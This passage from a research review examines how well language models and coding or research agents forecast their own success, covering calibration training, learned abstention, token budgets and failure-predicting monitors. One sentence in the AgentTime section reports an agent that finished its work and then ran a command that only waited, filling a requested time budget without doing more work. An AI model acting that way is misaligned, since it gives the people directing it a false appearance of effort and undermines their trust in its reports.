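| 30B, SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.878, 0.876 | 0.534, 0.443 |

The smaller model's early estimates are useful on mathematics and trivia. They average within about four percentage points of its accuracy and are clearly higher for the questions it gets right. The larger model's early estimate is about 0.9 whether it goes on to solve 82% of the problems or 5% of them, so it can't guide how much compute to spend. The good calibration scores come entirely from the second probability. The larger model had 400 steps of combined training and the smaller one only 100, so the longer training may have made the larger model's early estimates nearly constant.

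The original CoCA deals with this problem by applying the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence, and the accuracy reward only to the answer. When Li and colleagues applied both rewards to the whole response instead, AUROC on programming problems fell from 0.74 to 0.52. On mathematics, AUROC hardly changed and accuracy was 2.9 points higher. The simplified CoCA in Finlay and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate the rewards, which may be why it did so badly.

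Li and colleagues also compared CoCA with methods that estimate confidence after answering, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All the training was on mathematics.

| Method | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, programming | AUROC, factual questions | Tokens before the estimate is available (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCA, before reasoning | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 10 |
| RLCR, after the answer | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 840 |
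| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 9,549 |

Estimating success after writing the answer helps on mathematics, where the written work contains evidence about whether the answer is right. The mathematics figures are noisy, though, because half of the average comes from two AIME sets of 30 problems each. On the other two kinds of question, CoCA's early estimate is slightly better than RLCR's.

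The other way to get an early estimate is to use a probe on the activations of a model trained only for accuracy. In Li and colleagues' main experiment with the same 7-billion-parameter model, the probe ranked mathematics problems better than CoCA did (0.84 against 0.71). On programming, it ranked them worse (0.62 against 0.72) and had an ECE of 0.71, against 0.16 for CoCA. Training the model to state its own chance of success seems to make the estimates transfer better but the answers somewhat less accurate. CoCA scored 47.9% on mathematics, against 50.2% for the model with the probe.

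### Acting on the estimate

Budget-Efficient Thinking (BET), which Zhou and colleagues published in May 2026, trains a model to use its own estimate of whether it will succeed. Before reasoning, the model writes its chance of solving the problem and the share of the 16,384-token limit it expects to need, each as a number between 0 and 1. It then either works on the problem or declares it unsolvable, which it marks with a token budget of zero.

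The first stage of training teaches the format with 20,000 examples. The original model tries each training problem once. If it succeeds, the example uses that solution. If it fails, the example shows the model giving up almost immediately, although one failure is weak evidence that the model can't solve the problem. The model gives up in 6,931 of the examples. This stage lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 63.3% to 35.3%, and the second stage has to recover the lost accuracy.

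The second stage is reinforcement learning with 16 attempts per problem. These are the main rewards:

| What the attempt does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gives a right answer | +1 |
| Gives a wrong answer | Down to −0.20, in proportion to the tokens used |
| Gives up, and no attempt in the group succeeds | +0.10 |
| Gives up, and at least one attempt succeeds | −0.80 |

A right answer can also earn a bonus of up to 0.30 if it is shorter than the model's typical short solutions to that problem. This bonus applies only when more than a fifth of the group succeeds, so the model isn't rewarded for shortening its work on problems it rarely solves.

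Another reward scores the model's stated chance of success and its stated budget. If any attempt in the group succeeds, the model loses 0.10 times the gap between its stated chance and the group's success rate, plus 0.20 times the error in its stated budget. The budget penalty doubles when the budget is too small. If every attempt fails, the model loses 0.20 times its stated chance plus 0.10 times its stated budget.

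Unlike squared error, this rule doesn't reward honest probabilities. Suppose the model always fails 40% of the problems and always solves the rest, but can't tell which are which. The honest estimate of 0.6 loses 0.072 on average, while stating 0 loses 0.060. The stated chance may therefore work well as a signal for giving up but be a poor estimate of the chance of success. Zhou and colleagues report neither ECE nor AUROC for the stated chance.

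### What BET saves

Zhou and colleagues ran the original Qwen3-4B 16 times on each problem in Omni-MATH. It used nearly as many tokens on problems it never solved as on those it solved between 1 and 15 times. After training, the model used 92% fewer tokens on the problems the original never solved, 30% fewer on those the original sometimes solved, and 56% fewer on those the original always solved.

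The trained model gave up in 85.7% of its attempts at problems that the original had failed all 16 times. It almost never gave up on problems that the original had solved more than 20% of the time. Other training methods reduced compute on the unsolved problems much less. CODA, which rewards short answers to easy questions, still used 92% as much compute on the unsolved problems as the original model did.

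Accuracy rose slightly on average, even though abstentions counted as wrong answers. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks and over three benchmarks in science, narrative reasoning and logic, which were not used in training.

| Model | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: tokens per problem | Other subjects: accuracy | Other subjects: tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
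| Qwen3-4B | 73.6% → 74.9% | 10,500 → 4,600 | 62.4% → 63.5% | 6,600 → 2,900 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 61.2% → 64.4% | 8,500 → 4,100 | 38.8% → 39.8% | 5,500 → 2,300 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 14B | 68.0% → 69.7% | 7,400 → 3,900 | 45.5% → 47.6% | 4,900 → 2,300 |

The token savings are far too large to be due to chance. The accuracy gains are less certain, because the five evaluation runs behind each figure all use the same trained model, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the model were trained again. The savings outside mathematics are notable because using an external probe to decide when to stop had worked badly there.

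Zhou and colleagues then removed parts of the reward. The last column shows the compute used on problems that the original model never solved, as a share of the original model's compute on those problems.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Omni-MATH accuracy | Tokens per problem | Spending on unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.5% | 8,600 | 1.00 |
| Full BET | 55.6% | 3,800 | 0.08 |
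| No reward or penalty for giving up | 53.4% | 7,500 | 0.99 |
| No calibration rewards | 52.8% | 7,100 | 0.93 |
| No bonus for short solutions | 55.8% | 6,200 | 0.10 |

Without the calibration rewards, the model saved almost no tokens on unsolved problems, although it could still earn 0.10 for giving up on them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that giving up selectively depends on a reliable estimate of solvability. The experiment can't quite establish this, because the calibration rewards also directly encourage giving up. The model gives up by stating a budget of zero. If it instead states 0.5 for both numbers and all attempts fail, it loses 0.15, more than the reward for giving up. With only the budget part of the calibration rewards removed, the model used 12,100 tokens per problem, more than before any training.

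### Giving up too early

The large penalty is the main protection against giving up too early. If a problem has a 10% pass rate and each failed attempt uses the whole token limit, an attempt earns 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.08 on average, leaving aside the smaller rewards. If the model doesn't give up on any of the other 15 attempts, at least one of them succeeds 79% of the time, so giving up earns about −0.61 on average, which is much worse than trying.

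The protection weakens once the model has started to give up. If it would give up on all 16 attempts, the only real attempt is the one that Zhou and colleagues force, which fails 90% of the time on the same problem. For each of the other 15, the average reward is then 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = +0.01 for giving up and −0.08 for trying. If failed attempts run to full length, giving up has the higher average reward at any pass rate below about 14%. A habit of giving up can therefore persist on a problem where, without the habit, the model would try and be rewarded for trying.

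The same mechanism can hide improvement. If further training raises a pass rate from 0 to 10%, one forced attempt has only a 10% chance of revealing the change. Training ran for 300 steps of 64 problems, or 19,200 problems from a set of 20,000, so each problem came up about once. The model therefore has to learn about its improvement mostly from its successes on similar problems.

The second stage corrected most of the first stage's tendency to make models give up too early. On Omni-MATH problems that the original Qwen3-4B had solved at least once in 16 attempts, the rate of giving up fell from 9.3% to 0.7% during training. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it fell from 12.6% to 1.0%. These averages include many easy problems, where giving up is unlikely anyway. The risk of giving up too early is concentrated among problems that the original model solved one to three times in 16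 attempts, and among those it failed all 16 times but would have solved with more attempts.

That second group matters to anyone who wants to make many attempts at a hard problem. If the trained model gives up 85.7% of the time, getting 128 real attempts takes about 900 starts. The abandoned starts add few tokens to the total because they are very short. But the 85.7% is an average, and it may include problems on which the model gives up every time. Extra starts won't help with those unless the developer forces a real attempt, as the training procedure does.

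The reward for giving up lets a developer choose how much accuracy to trade for compute savings. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.10 cut Qwen3-4B's token use on Omni-MATH from 6,100 to 3,800 per problem and lowered accuracy from 56.2% to 55.6%. That trade is worthwhile for routine questions but not when each solution is worth thousands of attempts.

### Problems with no solution

In BET, "unsolvable" means only that the current model is unlikely to solve the problem. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains models to distinguish such problems from those that have no solution.

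The dataset pairs solvable and unsolvable puzzles, including mazes, graph problems and a game of combining numbers to make 24. A program checks that each unsolvable puzzle has no solution. A language model makes the unsolvable mathematics problems by inserting contradictions into AIME problems. The labels for these problems depend on checks by language models, and people also check the test set by hand.

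The model can give an answer, call the problem unsolvable, or say that the problem is beyond its capabilities. It gets a reward of 1 for a right answer or for correctly calling the problem unsolvable, and a penalty of 0.5 for calling a solvable problem unsolvable. If it says the problem is beyond its capabilities, it gets a reward when the group's success rate is below a target and a penalty when the rate is above it. The target rises during training.

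The 0.5 penalty for rejecting a solvable problem discourages the model from rejecting everything. For a weak model that solves 10% of solvable problems, without the penalty, answering has a higher expected reward than rejecting only when the estimated chance that the problem is unsolvable is below 9%. The penalty raises that threshold to 37.5%. But the training data also needs to include problems that really are unsolvable. When Peng and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the penalty but without such problems, it almost stopped calling anything unsolvable and identified only 4.2% of the unsolvable problems.

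With both, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on solvable problems rose from 43.4% to 69.4%, and the share of unsolvable problems it identified rose from 38.8% to 87.5%. But it identified only 40.4% of the altered AIME problems as unsolvable. It never labelled an AIME problem as beyond its capabilities, although it failed about 30% of the solvable ones. Training on puzzles and mathematics together evidently didn't teach it to identify mathematics problems beyond its own capabilities.

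A high recognition rate can also be misleading. The trained 1.7-billion-parameter model recognised 95.2% of the unsolvable easy mazes but solved none of the solvable ones. A model that called every maze unsolvable would get similar scores. The training also transferred weakly to new puzzles. On sliding-tile puzzles, which were not in the training data, the larger model recognised 15.8% of the unsolvable cases, up from none.

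Recognising that a problem has no solution may also save little compute, because the contradiction often appears only at the end of the reasoning. In one of Peng and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved a number theory problem's main condition, found only one candidate, and then found that this candidate violated another condition. The model could hardly have predicted that before it started reasoning.

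### Models that choose their own effort

A model can also choose how long to reason without stating a probability of success. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to begin each response by choosing one of three modes: almost no reasoning, short reasoning or long reasoning. An answer counted as wrong if it came after 1,024 tokens in the first mode or 3,000 in the second. The third mode had no separate limit.

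A correct answer earns a reward of up to 1.3 in the first mode and up to 1.2 in the second, but both rewards shrink with every token. In the third mode the reward is always 1. The first mode therefore gives the highest reward for correct solutions of up to about 800 tokens, the second for those between 800 and 3,000, and the third for anything longer.

Training tends to settle on a single mode, because a mode with a slight advantage is chosen more often and therefore reinforced more. Kassenaar and colleagues counter this by forcing some attempts into each mode at the start, then adjusting the training signal to encourage equal use of all three. Over three training runs, average length on MATH-500 fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, and accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. On the easier GSM8K problems, the model used 76% fewer tokens.

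The two brief modes were more accurate than the long one, so the model was evidently using them for easier problems. Its choice of mode is a rough estimate of how much reasoning a problem needs, but it isn't a probability, so its calibration can't be checked. The choice also doesn't distinguish hard problems from ones the model can't solve. A wrong answer gets no reward in any mode, so the model doesn't increase its reward by using a brief mode on a problem it can't solve, whereas BET penalizes every token of a failed attempt.

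The method also needs problems that vary in difficulty. An earlier version with two modes ended up using only one of them on Countdown, a number puzzle. Kassenaar and colleagues think this happened because the puzzles were all about equally hard, so the model had no difference in accuracy to learn from.

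## Predicting success on long agent tasks

An agent is a language model that uses tools. It runs a command or opens a web page, reads the result and chooses its next action, often dozens of times before it submits anything. Each attempt can cost hundreds of dollars, as it did on the Erdős conjectures. Few developers can afford the hundred attempts per problem needed to measure a pass rate precisely, and public records of coding agents often contain a single attempt per model and task. The decision whether to spend more compute also recurs after every tool call, because the agent could stop there.

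### Forecasts before a coding task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, began with short tasks. They asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks in one attempt, then separately had them write the programs. They warned the models in the prompt that predicting success and then failing would be a very serious mistake.

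Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Newer and more capable models were generally no less overconfident and no better at ranking. The Claude models were an exception. Their overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose, and their AUROC, which measures ranking, seemed to improve. Even so, most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

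### Contracts that can lose money

Barkan and colleagues tested how overconfidence affects decisions by offering each model a series of nine programming contracts. A correct program earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. Earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in the prompt so the model could learn from them.

If the model's chance of success is p, accepting a contract earns p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = (2p − 1) dollars on average. This is positive only when p is above 0.5. More generally, if success pays R and failure costs C, the threshold is C/(R + C).

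Suppose the true chance of success is 0.4 but the model's estimate is 0.7. The model accepts because its estimate implies an average gain of 40 cents, but it loses 20 cents on average. Its decision follows correctly from its estimate, so the loss comes entirely from the error in the estimate.

Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They built 512 sequences, one for each possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable tasks over nine contracts. A model that accepts every contract therefore earns nothing on average, as does one that declines every contract, while a perfect forecaster earns 50 cents per contract. They left out the 676 tasks that only some of the models had solved, so good contracts should have been easier to recognise than in ordinary work.

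Some models learned to decline more contracts. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half, and its profits rose. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. The Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 gained most from experience, but their AUROC improved only slightly. Every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50%, even though it could solve only half the tasks.

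Profits can rise without better discrimination because they depend on where the model sets its cutoff. Suppose a model rates 60% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones at 0.9, and the rest at 0.7. Its AUROC is 0.65 regardless of the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, it accepts every task and earns nothing. With a cutoff of 0.8, it accepts only the tasks rated 0.9 and earns 15 cents per contract.

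For each level of accumulated profit, Barkan and colleagues looked for the cutoff in estimated chance of success that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. These cutoffs matched most decisions, so they conclude that the models chose roughly rationally given their estimates. They also conclude that the models were risk-averse. For example, a model that risks a dollar to win a dollar only when it estimates at least a 70% chance of success weighs a loss about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as heavily as an equal gain.

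A model may also have a high cutoff because it is correcting for inflated estimates. The prompt told the models that failing a contract they had accepted was a sign of overconfidence, and that they should choose more carefully afterwards. The test of rationality is also lenient, because a low cutoff will match the decisions of any model that accepts nearly every contract, whatever its reasons.

Barkan and colleagues switched reasoning off in both experiments. Otherwise, a reasoning model could have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before giving a forecast. The results therefore don't show how well such a model forecasts with reasoning on.

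### Confidence while the agent works

The third experiment used longer tasks and included models with reasoning switched on. The tasks came from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 issues, such as bug reports, from real software projects, with tests that check each fix. Ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 of the issues, with up to 70 tool calls per issue. Each model estimated its chance of success after every call and gave a final estimate after submitting.

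All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose during the early steps and then fell below its starting level. They quickly became confident on the issues they would solve, but their confidence on the others slowly caught up. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became substantially less overconfident. For four of the ten models, all four from OpenAI, the estimate after submission separated solved issues from unsolved ones significantly better than the estimate after the first tool call. Reasoning models did no better than the others. The newest models in the experiment, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, have since been superseded.

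Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (February 2026) reported a similar test in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using slightly newer models on 100 harder tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. A second agent, running on the same model as the agent doing the work, made the estimates. Before the attempt, this assessor could read the code but not run or change it. During the attempt it saw the work so far, and afterwards it saw the proposed fix. Each cell in the table gives the average estimate, then the AUROC.

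| Model | True success rate | Before | 75% of the way through | After | After, told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70%, 0.62 | 47%, 0.53 | 73%, 0.58 | 61%, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 77%, 0.51 | 62%, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 | 61%, 0.55 | 47%, 0.64 |

For all three models, the estimate made before the attempt ranked the tasks slightly better than the one made after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix reassures the assessor. With only 100 tasks, each AUROC is uncertain by about ±0.12, so the differences could be chance. The overconfidence is far too large to be chance. Always stating each model's true success rate would give Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. No estimate made before or after the attempt beat that baseline for any of the models, and Gemini's were not close.

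Confidence fell during most of GPT's attempts and nearly all of Claude's. It fell by about the same amount in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed. At the 75% mark, Claude's assessor was underconfident. A rule that stops an attempt when confidence falls would have stopped successful attempts as well as failing ones.

### Changing the prompt or the assessor

Telling the assessor to look for bugs made it less overconfident for every model, but raised the price per task from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT, the estimates fell equally on successful and failed attempts, so the new prompt did not help tell them apart. Ordinary recalibration lowered the expected calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the new prompt, but always answering 35% would also score close to zero. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more on failed attempts, as they should with a useful prompt, but neither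 difference was statistically significant.

Having a different model assess the work didn't clearly help either. In a test on 25 tasks, GPT gave its own fixes an average 74% chance of being correct and Gemini's 51%, so it was less overconfident about Gemini's work. But its estimates for Gemini's fixes had an AUROC of 0.39, worse than chance. Gemini was more confident in GPT's fixes (91%) than in its own (72%). Before the attempts, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

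### Models from the second half of 2026

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* reports the clearest recent test. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and its estimates averaged 61.7%. The model then worked on the conjectures for almost three weeks in August 2026 and resolved nine, or 10.3%.

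| Forecast | Conjectures | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0% |

Under the terms of Barkan and colleagues' contracts, the model would have accepted all 87 conjectures and lost $69. It resolved four of the 17 that it rated at 75% or higher, so accepting only those would still have lost $9. Its success rate was 23.5% on those 17, compared with 7.1% on the rest.

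The AUROC of 0.714 is based on nine successes, five of them from two groups of related problems, so its margin of error is at least 0.2 either way. The experiment also did not fix a budget for each conjecture. The model had picked problems it predicted it could resolve in one or two sessions, so the long campaign should have made its forecasts easier to meet.

No published test appears to compare the success forecasts of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 with their results on long tasks. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested both models and GPT-5.6 Sol on 222 tasks, including software engineering, web research and question answering, and found that the agents mostly overestimated how long a task would take them. Time estimates matter because a budget depends on the resources an attempt will use as well as its chance of success. Overestimating time would discourage worthwhile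 attempts, whereas overconfidence about success encourages poor ones.

The models also differed in how well they followed a time budget. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told each agent to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its attempts, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times longer, Astra worked about 12 times longer and Fable only about twice as long. But in 14 of 158 Astra attempts that the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command that simply waited instead of doing more work.

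### Hard tasks and bad attempts

The agent counterpart of token-level stopping is a monitor that reads the agent's commands and their results, and stops an attempt that looks likely to fail. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) points out that an attempt can fail because the issue is hard, the model is weak, or that particular attempt went wrong. A fresh attempt by the same model is likely to help only in the last case.

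Shi and Assunção trained monitors on attempts by seven models at SWE-Bench Verified issues, with one attempt per model and issue. After 20 steps, the monitors predicted failure with an AUROC of about 0.62. A score based only on how often 16 other models had failed the issue reached 0.92. When only one of two models solved an issue, picking the generally weaker model identified the failure more often than the monitors did. Once Shi and Assunção accounted for the issue and the model, the text of the attempt did not measurably improve the predictions.

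The monitors were simple and didn't see the issue's description. But AUROC hides the weakness, because 99.66% of the pairs of failed and successful attempts in this test came from different issues, so a monitor can score well by recognising hard issues without detecting that anything has gone wrong in the attempt.

Larger datasets with repeated attempts allow a more direct test. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 147,002 attempts by coding agents, in four combinations of model and agent software, to test whether a monitor could tell successful from failed attempts at the same issue after 20,000 tokens. In the largest dataset, 88% of agents had run tests by then and 33% had edited code. The AUROC was still about 0.50, no better than chance, even for a small language model trained specifically for this comparison. It rose to 0.56 at 60,000 tokens, when only 23%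 of the attempts were still running.

Srinivasan and colleagues then replayed the recorded attempts with a limit of 75,000 tokens per issue. In one version, a monitor stopped the lower-scoring half of the active attempts at 20,000 tokens and replaced each with a fresh attempt at the same issue. In another, they restarted the same number of attempts, chosen at random. The table gives the share of issues solved.

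| Agent software and model | No restarts | Lower-scoring half restarted | Random restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

Letting the attempt continue was best in every row. A new attempt has only 55,000 tokens left, and because the monitor can't detect bad attempts, the attempt it stops was as likely to succeed as any other at that issue. Continuing solved more issues with fewer tokens in 216 of the 224 combinations of agent, token limit and stopping threshold. Where the monitor did better than random restarts, almost all of the advantage came from which issues were restarted. Stopping without starting a new attempt would save tokens, but if the monitor can only detect hard issues, skipping them before using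 the first 20,000 tokens would be better.

### A monitor that saves compute

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports more success. Its monitor, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, reads the issue and the agent's eight most recent steps. The monitor learns to predict both the final result and how many of the failing tests the current code would pass, which gives it more to learn from than success or failure alone. Attempts can last up to 100 steps, and the monitor raises no alarm during the first 20.

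Wang and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor would stop about 5% of the attempts that would have succeeded. At this setting, it saved 14.6% to 20.4% of the tokens across four models. The largest saving was for Qwen3.6-27B, whose solve rate fell by about three percentage points from 66.6% without a monitor. A rule that used only the number of steps saved 11.4%, more than half as much as the monitor.

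These savings are consistent with the near-chance results for attempts at the same issue, because the monitor can save tokens just by identifying issues that the model usually fails. It can also use later evidence than Srinivasan and colleagues' restart rule, which acted at 20,000 tokens.

Wang and colleagues also used the alarms to restart attempts, with a looser threshold that interrupted about 25% of the attempts that would have succeeded. Restarting from nothing raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 66.6% to 66.8%. Giving the model the code changes from the old attempt, which it could use or ignore, raised the rate to 71.8%, so most of the benefit came from keeping partial work. This version doesn't save compute, however. At a stricter threshold, it solved 3 to 4 percentage points more issues for three models but used 20.5% to 36.9% more tokens.

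### Research tasks

Early signals also predict success poorly when agents search the web. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models state their confidence at every step of difficult research questions. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of attempts succeeded. Stated confidence had an AUROC of about 0.60, and token-based signals did no better. At the final step, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.85.

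Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to changes of direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions with answers that are hard to find online, 87% of attempts contained at least one explicit change of direction, and the average was 8.5 per attempt. An agent's confidence in a line of search is weak evidence of the outcome if the agent later abandons that line. On command-line tasks, where agents changed direction less often, the AUROC at the halfway point was between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. These figures also combine results from different tasks, so they may mostly reflect task difficulty.

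The final estimates are much better than those of Kaddour and colleagues' assessors, perhaps because an agent can check a research answer against each clue in the question, while a software fix has to pass tests the agent can't see. Li and colleagues found that letting the agent finish, then retrying if its final confidence was low, gave higher accuracy than intervening midway, for a similar number of steps. Because the estimate is used only after the agent finishes, this method doesn't save compute on the current attempt.

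### Training an agent to forecast its result

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to state its chance of eventual success at every step of ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The reward compared each estimate with the final outcome. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward used. Hathidara notes that much of this improvement came from the agent learning that success is rare.

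Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent got better at predicting which tasks it would fail, but not at predicting which of its attempts at the same task would succeed. In a second game, TextWorld, its predictions about attempts at the same task did improve during the first few steps.

Training mainly made the agent's confidence useful earlier. At the first step, AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, so the agent could rank tasks to some extent from the start. But if a developer picked half of the tasks by average confidence over the first three steps, the agent succeeded on about 36% of them without the training and 35% to 36% with it.
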